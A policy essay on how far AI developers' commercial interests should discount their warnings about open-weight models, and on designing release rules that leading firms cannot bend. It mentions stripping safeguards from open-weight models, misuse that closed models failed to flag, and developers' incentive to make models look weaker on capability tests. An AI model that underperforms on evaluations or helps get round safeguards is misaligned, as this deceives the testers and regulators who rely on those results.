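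Most real arguments rely partly on the speaker's word and partly on reasoning. Bondy (2016) explains in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* that speakers often ask listeners to accept some premises on their word. This is normally reasonable, because people are generally truthful when they have no ulterior motive. A vested interest makes the speaker's word weaker evidence, so a listener who knows nothing else about the premises can justifiably remain sceptical of them. However, Bondy doubts that a speaker's interest could ever be a reason to reject the step from the premises to the conclusion. Whether true premises support a conclusion does not depend on who states them.

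*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* adds that someone who doubts a claim that rests on a person's word is responding to a statement, not to an argument. "Anthropic profits from saying this" can therefore be a fair response to Anthropic's description of an unreleased model, but not to AISI's test scores, even when Anthropic quotes them.

Philosophers call judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her position could still be right. If she had adopted it even though it cost her donations, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make her position right. Similarly, a biologist who has no AI model to sell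 can be wrong about open weights.

Klement also explains why a bad origin seldom shows that a belief is false. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, will be right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false because of its origin, a critic would have to show that it came from an "anti-reliable" source, one that is wrong more often than right. A closed developer gains from warnings about open weights whether or not the danger is real, which makes its warnings less reliable but not anti-reliable.

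Klement thinks it is fair to attack the origin of a belief when the belief itself is used as evidence. For example, people sometimes argue that those who know AI best wouldn't be worried about it if there were no danger. A critic can reply that the worry has another explanation, such as profit. This reply undermines the argument without showing that the danger is imaginary, and it works better against company executives than against worried researchers who sell no models.

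### When it is fair to bring up bias

In a circumstantial ad hominem, a critic rejects a view because the speaker's circumstances give them a selfish reason to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within legal limits. The measurements could be sound even if people dismiss the studies as self-serving.

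According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton thought that such attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue.

*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses a conversation about acid rain. Wilma says that reports of the problem are exaggerated and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider his remark useful, especially if Wilma had not mentioned the connection herself. It shifts the burden of proof to her, so she has to offer something better than her word. Bob would commit a fallacy if he treated his remark as settling the matter.

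Bob can accuse Wilma of bias if she calls acid rain a minor problem, and he can ask why she works for a coal company if she calls it a serious one. Amodei has a similar problem. Critics say he is protecting Anthropic's sales when he warns about open weights, but if he called them harmless, the same critics could ask why Anthropic has never published any. Krabbe and Walton's solution is to leave the speaker some way to answer. Wilma could admit that people would expect a coal director to hold her opinion, then point out that an independent agency reached the same conclusion. A closed developer can cite AISI's measurements of the lag in the same way, but it can't give this answer for a claim that only its own staff can confirm.

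Some critics go further and say that nobody should ever believe a closed developer about risk. Krabbe and Walton call this kind of argument "poisoning the well", because it excludes someone from the discussion whatever evidence they bring. They think it is most often legitimate to question someone's credibility when hard evidence is lacking and people have to rely on witnesses or authorities, as in cross-examination in court.

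*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes further than Walton and denies that there is a distinct ad hominem fallacy. In the dispute over open weights, a critic who brings up a company's profits should be able to name the claim that depends on trusting the company, whether or not such a fallacy exists.

### How much a warning is worth

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford encyclopedia describes, measure the strength of an argument by how much it should change a listener's degree of belief. They use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50% chance that publishing a certain model's weights would be a serious risk, which is the same as odds of 1 to 1. After someone warns about the model, the rule gives

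*new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the risk is serious ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)*

A disinterested expert might warn 80% of the time if a risk were serious and 20% of the time if it were not. That warning is four times as likely if the risk is serious, so it would raise a reader's estimate that the risk is serious from 50% to 80%. A company that profits from warnings might give one 95% of the time if the risk were serious and 76% of the time if it were not. Its warning is only 1.25 times as likely if the risk is serious, so it would raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to about 56%.

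| Speaker | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Interested company | 95% | 76% | 56% | 17% |
| Company that always warns | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never silent |

These percentages are invented, but they show that a company's motive can make its warning useless as evidence, which puts the lawmaker back at 50%. The lawmaker would have reason to go below 50% only if the company warned more often when the risk was not serious than when it was.

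A company whose tests showed that its own product was dangerous might keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, while a company with a harmless product might boast about its frightening power. It is harder to see why a closed developer would warn less about other companies' open-weight models when those models really were dangerous.

The interested company's silence would be much more informative than its warning, lowering the probability from 50% to about 17%. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes this point about foreign policy, building on a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to problems in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a general who nearly always favours military action advises against an attack, the president has good reason to pay attention. But such surprises are rare. In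 the example, the company would stay silent only about 15% of the time.

Warnings from several companies with a stake in the outcome could together provide as much evidence as one expert's warning. If six such companies judged the risk independently and all warned of it, the probability that the risk is real would rise to about 79%. But closed developers read the same research and have similar incentives, so six warnings from them are weaker evidence than six independent ones.

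The result also depends on the starting point. A sceptic who started at 5% would rise to about 17% after the expert's warning but only to about 6% after the company's.

### What interested parties choose to publish

So far the company has only had to choose between warning and saying nothing. Real companies publish test results, case studies and charts, and they can mislead people without saying anything false by choosing which ones to publish. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than another. The chart could be accurate, but the salesman chose which furnaces to compare, and he might not have shown the chart if it had favoured a model he didn't sell.

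The same can happen with tests of AI models. Suppose a model doesn't help people plan an attack, and its developer runs ten separate experiments to check. If each experiment has a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The developer could then publish only that experiment without saying anything false.

A sceptical official can guard against selective publication by assuming that any result the company withholds is bad for its case. The company then does better to publish everything except its worst results, because withholding any other result would make it look worse than it is. This works only if the official knows which experiments the company ran, since the company doesn't have to explain missing results from experiments it never disclosed.

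Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out the facts. They assumed that companies can withhold information but that whatever they provide can be verified. An official who understands both the subject and the companies' motives may be able to learn the facts without competition between them. Competition is not generally enough when the official is poorly informed or too trusting, although it helps more if the companies' interests are strongly opposed.

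Closed developers and Nvidia disagree strongly about open weights, so each has a reason to publish what the other leaves out. Nvidia can report how defenders use open models, and Anthropic can report how easily people remove those models' safeguards. But Nvidia has never seen Anthropic's records of how customers misuse Claude, so it cannot publish them. Rivalry also gives neither side a reason to publish facts that both would prefer to hide.

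Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

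Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also about 17% less likely to match their results. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show a difference.

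Cochrane's reviewers could not explain the gap by careless methods, because sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks of method and did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, designs the trial and presents the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its new drug with too small a dose of an old one in an otherwise well-run trial. Bias may also not explain the whole gap, since companies have reason to drop unpromising drugs before paying for a large trial.

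More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Knowing who paid for a study is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't show what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Of the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role.

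The drug studies are a good reason to suspect sponsored AI research, but they don't show how much to discount it. Researchers can measure the bias in medicine because most trials declare their funding and many are similar enough to combine. Studies of how much AI models add to the risk of an attack are few and differ greatly. The direction of the bias is also less obvious. A closed developer gains if people think open weights are dangerous, but it also wants customers and regulators to think its own models are safe. The reassuring result of OpenAI's experiment on biological weapons suited its interest in selling a chatbot, even though warnings about the danger would have strengthened the case against open weights.

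### Which premises depend on a developer's word

Outsiders can test some premises of the time-window argument, but only a developer's staff can confirm others. The table sorts the main claims people make for the argument.

| Claim | Who can check it | How much a developer's motive matters |
|---|---|---|
| How far released open-weight models lag released closed ones | Anyone who can run the tests | Little |
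| What each model costs to use | Anyone | Little |
| How easily people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards | Anyone with the weights | Little |
| What a model on restricted release can do | Testers whom the developer admits | Some |
| How many flaws defenders fix during the lag | Partly anyone, from published fixes | Some |
| What an unreleased model can do | The developer | A lot |
| How often customers misuse a closed model | Mainly the developer | A lot |
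| How much a rival distilled from a closed model | The developer and the rival | A lot |
| How much harm would follow if everyone had the capability | Nobody yet | A lot, if the forecast rests on private evidence |

Someone who distrusted everything Anthropic and OpenAI said would still have good evidence for the first two premises, that closed models reach dangerous capabilities first and that open-weight models follow some months later. AISI, Epoch AI and Raschka all found a lag, using tests that others can repeat. Claims about what is coming next depend more on trusting the developer. If a developer says that its unreleased model is a much bigger jump than the last one, and that society therefore needs more time, outsiders have little evidence for judging that claim until someone else tests the model.

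AISI made some of this private evidence public when it tested Mythos Preview, but it still needed Anthropic's cooperation to do so. A developer could give testers access to the models that support its case and delay access to the others. The testers would then report honest scores for a selection of models that the developer had made.

Reports of misuse are especially hard to interpret. When a closed developer announces that it has banned a group of hackers, the announcement suggests that people want to misuse AI and that closed access lets the company stop them. But the company can report only the misuse it noticed, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 flagged very few requests from the hacker in Addis Ababa. A company that missed most misuse of its models could honestly publish the same reassuring report as one that caught nearly all of it.

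It is easier to check whether defenders use the lag well, though only partly. Anyone can count published fixes, but the public relies largely on what Anthropic and its partners choose to report to know how many flaws the partners found with Mythos and how many of those a later open-weight model would have found. Those figures are needed to settle Lambert's question about whether the window mattered.

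No test can settle the fourth premise, that a longer lag is worth the harm it does. Outsiders can estimate what customers lose when a cheap model arrives late, but people will still disagree about how much of that loss to accept for a smaller chance of disaster. A developer has no special authority here, and its interest in the outcome is a reason to look for harms it has left out, such as higher prices and weaker competition. Bondy notes that even a good argument can fail to establish its conclusion if it ignores well-known opposing arguments.

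### Lawmakers who cannot check everything

A senator with a few staff members cannot check a safety argument's premises by rerunning AISI's tests. Legislators hear from hundreds of interested parties and have to decide before anyone has examined most of their claims. Distrusting whoever stands to gain is a quick rule that often works, and a legislator who ignored motive would be easy to exploit.

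That is a good reason to discount a warning from an interested party. In the Bayesian example, the lawmaker trusts the company less than the expert because the company has a stake in the outcome. But this doesn't justify concluding that the danger is small because the people who warn about it are selling something. A lawmaker who gives a warning no weight should believe whatever they believed before hearing it.

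How much the discount matters also depends on the stakes. Suppose a short delay is worthwhile when the probability of a serious risk, multiplied by the harm the delay would prevent, exceeds the harm the delay would do. If the delay would prevent ten times as much harm as it does, it is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. The lawmaker should then support it after a warning from anyone in the example, and even if the interested company says nothing. If the delay would prevent only one and a half times as much harm as it does, the probability has to exceed 67%. The lawmaker's decision would then depend on the speaker's motive, because the expert's warning would justify the delay and the company's would not.

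Lawmakers can also have the most important claims tested independently. Suppose a government laboratory runs a test whose result is nine times as likely if the risk is serious as if it is not. That result would raise a probability of 50% to 90%, and a probability of 56% to about 92%, so whether the lawmaker had believed the company would make little difference. Because time for checking is limited, this is a reason to use it on claims that would change the decision and that rest mainly on a company's word.

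Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* distinguishes between making decisions and giving arguments. A judge with a personal interest in a case has to step aside because a biased judge may decide badly, but the court still listens to lawyers who are paid to be partial. By the same reasoning, the case against letting Anthropic decide which rival models may be released is strong, and the case against letting it testify is much weaker. A lawmaker who refused to hear the company would also miss its testimony when it had found nothing alarming.

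### Sellers of chips, cloud services and open models

Nvidia, Microsoft and investors in startups that use open models gain when lawmakers think open weights are safe. Suppose one of these companies would reassure a lawmaker 95% of the time if the risk were not serious and 76% of the time if it were. Its reassurance should lower the lawmaker's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious from 50% to about 44%. If Anthropic had already warned the lawmaker, with the probabilities in the table, and the two companies had judged the risk independently, the reassurance would bring the estimate back to exactly 50%.

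With the same numbers, a warning from a seller of open models would raise the lawmaker's belief to about 83%, slightly more than the disinterested expert's warning would. Z.ai's admission about the risks of open weights therefore deserves attention, though somewhat less than this calculation suggests, because Z.ai may also have wanted to reassure governments.

The difference between argument and testimony also applies to these companies. Nvidia's letter argues that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company's staff would miss. Nvidia's chip sales don't refute that argument, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't refute the time-window argument. But when a cloud company says that it sees little misuse of the open models it hosts, it is giving testimony about records that outsiders can't inspect. The company also can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

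Developers of open-weight models have one advantage here, in that outsiders can check more of their claims. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, for example, other people can test how good it is at hacking without Moonshot's permission. But they cannot check how much Moonshot's change to the training data reduced that ability unless Moonshot also releases a version trained without the change.

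The accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 is much harder to check. Anthropic has records of who used its model, Moonshot knows what it trained on, and each company has a commercial reason for its account. Kratsios made the accusation on behalf of a government that was competing with China. For anyone who hasn't seen the records, Anthropic's support for the accusation and Moonshot's denial are both weak evidence.

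## Writing release rules that leading firms cannot bend

A release rule governs when a developer may sell access to a model or publish its weights. Lawmakers would need to know less about a company's motives if the rule gave it little to gain from exaggerating or hiding a danger. The rule must specify which models it covers, who tests them and against what standard, who is exempt, who decides, how long a restriction lasts and who can appeal. A leading firm could publicly support the rule and still shape any of these details in its own favour.

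### Rules in force and before Congress

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Developers must evaluate such models, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says the Illinois law stands out for requiring independent audits.

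Congress has passed nothing comparable. The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 Trahan had revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and that there were also two stronger proposals. None of the three would override stricter state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden parts of them. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

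AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

| Rule | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
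|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the European Commission can run its own tests | Yes | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No | In force |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | No | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency | Revised, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Discussion draft |
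| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Yes, because release needs approval | New bill, not passed |

### Which models the rule covers

A closed developer would find it easiest to support a rule that applied only to open weights, since the developer would never have to comply. Mishcon de Reya adds that such a rule would be hard to justify in law, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm rather than how a company licenses its product.

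The amount of computing used in training is a more neutral trigger and leaves little to argue about, but it goes out of date. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. A capability that first took 3 × 10^26 operations would take 10^26 a year later, so a law with that threshold would cover the first developers to reach the capability and miss many that followed. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but never lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, recommends the reverse.

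A leading firm could also use a computing threshold to avoid reporting on a product. It could train a very large model for internal use, distil it into a smaller model that stays under the threshold, and sell the smaller model.

Measured capability is closer to what matters, but someone has to choose the tests and the pass mark, and the leading firms know the most about both. A closed developer might suggest a pass mark so strict that only closed models could meet it. Mishcon de Reya accepts capability thresholds but says AI labs should not set them alone. If a high score brings extra duties, developers also have a reason to make a model look weaker than it is, so testers need enough access and time to get its best performance.

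The two triggers work better together. The amount of computing used can determine which developers must submit a model for testing, and the test results can determine whether any restriction follows. Officials could also require developers to submit a smaller model if outside tests showed that it was dangerous.

### What the tester compares it with

A test score alone doesn't show how much danger a release would add. The marginal-risk approach of Kapoor and colleagues requires a comparison with what people can already do. A leading firm would gain from a rule that left its own products out of that comparison.

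Both SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act exclude the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already public. The federal text also counts help with weapons as one kind of catastrophic risk only if it is help "that is not publicly available". This might let the developer of an open-weight model argue that older downloadable models already give the same help. A company with good lawyers would benefit more from this uncertainty than a small company would.

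Regulators have a reason to leave other AI models out of the comparison when they judge how much danger a new one adds. If each release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, ten small increases can add up to a large one that no regulator would have allowed at once. But excluding all AI models is crude, because harm that people can already do with an old model then counts against the new one. A regulator could instead compare the new model with everything now available and also limit the total increase in danger since a fixed date.

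### Who tests

The July text requires "very large" developers to hire a licensed verification organisation. About five companies fall into this group, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The government would check that each verifier was independent of the AI industry, and could revoke its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe. But the developer would still choose its verifier. With so few possible clients, a verifier might work for only two and lose half its income if one left.

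Evidence from another industry suggests that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

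An AI regulator could copy most of this by charging developers a fee based on their size and assigning the verifiers itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because testing an AI model involves more judgement than taking a reading from a chimney.

Using government testers prevents companies from choosing their own examiners, but the testers need to know as much as the companies do. Most people with that knowledge work in the industry, used to work there, or could earn far more there. Evaluators based inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would see more than visitors but might come to share the company's view of what is normal. Rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before taking a job at an AI company would help somewhat.

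A leading firm could also weaken a public tester by keeping it underfunded. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July text gave the new regulator no money and no power to demand documents. Such an agency would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell it.

### What the tester publishes

Under the July text, a developer must publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists what the developer may redact, including trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. The government gets the full version, and a state attorney general could ask the government to review a redaction in a verifier's report.

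Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how a model helped design a virus could help an attacker. But a company might call an embarrassing score a trade secret, or choose which tests to run. A rule could prevent most of this by fixing the list of tests before anyone knows the results and requiring a score for every test, even where the details stay secret. The tester should keep some questions private, or developers will train their models on them.

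Publishing scores also makes double standards easier to spot. For example, anyone could question a regulator's decision to delay an open-weight model for a score that three closed models had already reached.

### Exemptions for small developers and research

Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, Amodei wrote in an August post quoted by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei pointed to exemptions based on revenue or spending on training. The July text has similar tiers:

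| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer above 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each model, report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed verifier |

These tiers would spare most startups the expensive duties. But the computing total includes a model's original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapted a frontier open-weight model might have to file a report on its version even if it had done only a thousandth of the computing. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing that the startup itself used.

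The research exemption could help leading firms more. Under the July text, sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. Researchers need that exemption, but a closed developer could give its biggest customers months of early access and call them evaluators. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this with a public download. Forbidding developers to charge evaluators, or limiting the number of evaluators, would make the exemption harder to abuse.

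Kahn compares AI regulation with food safety rules, which restaurant chains can follow more easily than family businesses, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is fair for companies that build products on existing models, but less so for developers of the most advanced models, who are so few that losing one or two would matter.

### What an exemption for openness does

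The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from writing the technical documentation that others owe to regulators and customers, unless the model poses systemic risk. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) criticises the Act for offering this exemption without demanding enough openness about datasets, although the Act does require a public summary of the training data.

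Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, studied how such an exemption changes what developers do. Their model has two players. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular task. The game goes as follows:

1. A regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty for models that fall short. The penalty can stand for the cost of the duties that open models escape.
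2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how open to make its model, or withholds it altogether.
4. The specialist decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it.

Openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper and earns the generalist some reputation, but it costs the generalist effort and licence fees. The generalist keeps its model closed if

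*p < θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]*

The penalty is *p* and the required openness is *θ*. The model's performance is *α₀* before the specialist's work and *α₁* after it. The generalist receives a share *δ* of the revenue from a closed model. Per unit of performance, the generalist's reputational gain from openness is *ε* and the cost of running the model is *c*.

Suppose performance is 1 before and after, the generalist's share is 0.5, the reputational gain is 0.1 and the running cost is 0.01. If the required openness is 0.2, the generalist stays closed unless the penalty exceeds about 0.28, or 28% of the product's revenue. Doubling the required openness doubles that figure to 0.56. The generalist earns only 0.49 from a closed model before any penalty, so at that point it would rather withdraw the model than open it or pay. (This holds the revenue split fixed, whereas in the full model it changes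 with the rule.)

The main result is that the rule's effect depends on how good the model was initially. For a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the generalist opens the model and the specialist improves it a lot. For a strong model, the rule can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. If the penalty is too small, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed.

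A leading firm can treat the loss of an exemption like the EU's as a business expense, so the exemption is most likely to change the behaviour of companies behind the frontier. Companies that already publish weights have a reason to bend the rule, since a loose definition of "open" lets them claim the exemption while keeping their data secret.

Qiu and colleagues treat openness as a good thing and leave out the harm people could do with an AI model. Their analysis also includes only one generalist, so it can't show how a rule affects competition between a closed developer and an open one. Rewarding the developer of a dangerous model for publishing the weights could increase the harm, so the EU has good reason to withdraw the exemption from models with systemic risk.

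### Who decides, and for how long

If every release needs approval, as under the MONITOR Act, an agency can delay a model just by being slow. Sacks warned in August that a new AI regulator would create "long queues". A leading firm could withstand the delay most easily. Automatic approval after a deadline would limit the damage, provided the countdown paused while a developer was withholding information.

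The FRONTIER Act reverses the default by letting developers release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That is a high bar, but a firm that wanted to stop a rival would have to persuade only the Secretary that the rival's model meets it. The July text requires written reasons and notice to Congress within three days. It also makes this process the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would rule out a repeat of the June letter that took Fable 5 off the market.

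Restrictions would also expire, a provisional order after 45 days at most and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The time limits matter because a closed developer profits for as long as the delay lasts. At the earlier example's rate of about $280 million a month, 45 days would be worth about $420 million to Anthropic, and both periods together about $1.26 billion.

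Expiry dates also have a drawback, because each renewal is another chance to lobby, and companies with permanent staff in Washington will lobby at every one. Requiring specific evidence for renewal would help, such as how many of the flaws that a model can find are still unfixed. If that number had stopped falling, more delay would achieve little and the restriction should end.

### Appeals and outside groups

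A developer that receives a provisional order can ask for a hearing within ten days. The government then has 30 days to decide and must justify the order. A court can review only a final order, and the restriction normally stays in force until the court rules. This stops a rich company from using a lawsuit to keep a dangerous model on sale, but a small company could run out of money before a judge hears its case.

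Only the developer has these rights. The people at risk could not request a hearing if the Secretary refused to act against a leading firm, and neither could the researchers and startups waiting for a blocked open-weight model.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for this kind of imbalance in *Tripartism* (1991). They worried that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years may come to cooperate at the public's expense. They would let a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and sue as the regulator can. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. They would also let other groups compete for its place, to keep it honest.

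The July text gives outsiders much less. They can comment on draft regulations, as with most federal rules, and report incidents that the regulator may choose to review. Informal pressure can still work. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says she and Obernolte narrowed the bill's limits on state law after criticism from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which then endorsed the bill.

For AI, one group would not be enough, because the public has an interest both in safety and in access to cheap models. A regulator could admit one group that represents likely victims, such as hospitals, and another that represents users of open models. Both should disclose their donors, since companies and philanthropists with a stake in the outcome fund many such groups. Full access to tests on biological weapons would be dangerous, so the groups would need a few members with security clearance. Competitors should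 not be able to sue, because a closed developer could use lawsuits to delay every open release.

### A closed model and its open match

Suppose a closed model went on sale in January, and in July another company wants to publish the weights of a model just as good at hacking. A government laboratory runs 1,000 simulated attacks by people of modest skill. Of these, 20 succeed without AI, 50 succeed with the best open-weight model already available, and 60 succeed with the closed model with its filters and account bans in place. With the new open-weight model, 100 succeed, because the attackers can strip out its safeguards. The rule allows a release that adds no more than 30 successful attacks to what people can already do.

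| Comparison | Closed model in January | Open-weight model in July |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Adds 40, fails | Adds 80, fails |
| Everything attackers can already use | Adds 10, passes | Adds 40, fails |
| The same, but the closed model's safeguards stop almost nothing | Adds 45, fails | Adds 5, passes |

In the middle row, the same test allows the closed model and blocks an equally capable open one. The open model does lead to more successful attacks in this example, and a test that ignored them would also have to ignore the closed developer's monitoring. Advocates of openness could still object that the rule puts open models at a disadvantage because they are open. The fairest available answer is to keep the delay short and then repeat the test. If software makers fix enough flaws in 90 days that 75 attacks succeed with the open-weight model and 55 with the closed one, the release adds only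 20 attacks and can go ahead.

The last row assumes that 95 attacks succeed with the closed model and that the model went on sale anyway, perhaps before the law took effect. Its developer then can't argue for delaying the open-weight model, because attackers already get nearly the same help from the closed one. The case of the hacker in Addis Ababa suggests that this scenario is realistic. A rule that relies on tests of safeguards, instead of assuming that they work, gives closed developers a reason to improve them.

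The closed developer could fix its safeguards in August, but nobody can take back the weights once they are released. The regulator might therefore give the closed developer 30 days to make the fix before deciding on the open release. It would grant no extensions, because the developer could otherwise delay its rival indefinitely by promising a fix.

Actual laws would not treat the two models as this imaginary rule does. If both took more than 10^26 operations to train, the EU would require the same evaluations of each. California would require a report on each, but a safety framework only from a company with enough revenue. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend either model, but after release the Secretary could effectively withdraw only the closed one. An official worried about the open-weight model would therefore have to act before publication, with less evidence. Özcan and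 colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code for developers likewise emphasises safeguards before release, because monitoring open weights afterwards is difficult.

### Developers in other countries

If the July open-weight model came from Moonshot, an American law might do little to stop its release. Sacks objects that China won't adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but those rules don't prevent a company from publishing weights.

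The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in American or foreign commerce, which appears to include a Chinese company that sells access to Americans. An emergency order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer get around it. That might include American companies that host the model, but not a criminal who has downloaded a copy. In that case, the order would mainly hold back competition, as would the ban that Amodei disavowed.

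Comparing new models with those already available would prevent some of this harm. Once Moonshot has published a model, an equally capable American one adds little risk, so American developers should be free to publish theirs. SB 53 and the July federal text work against this by excluding other AI models, so an American company could be held responsible for a danger already posed by a model that anyone can download from China.
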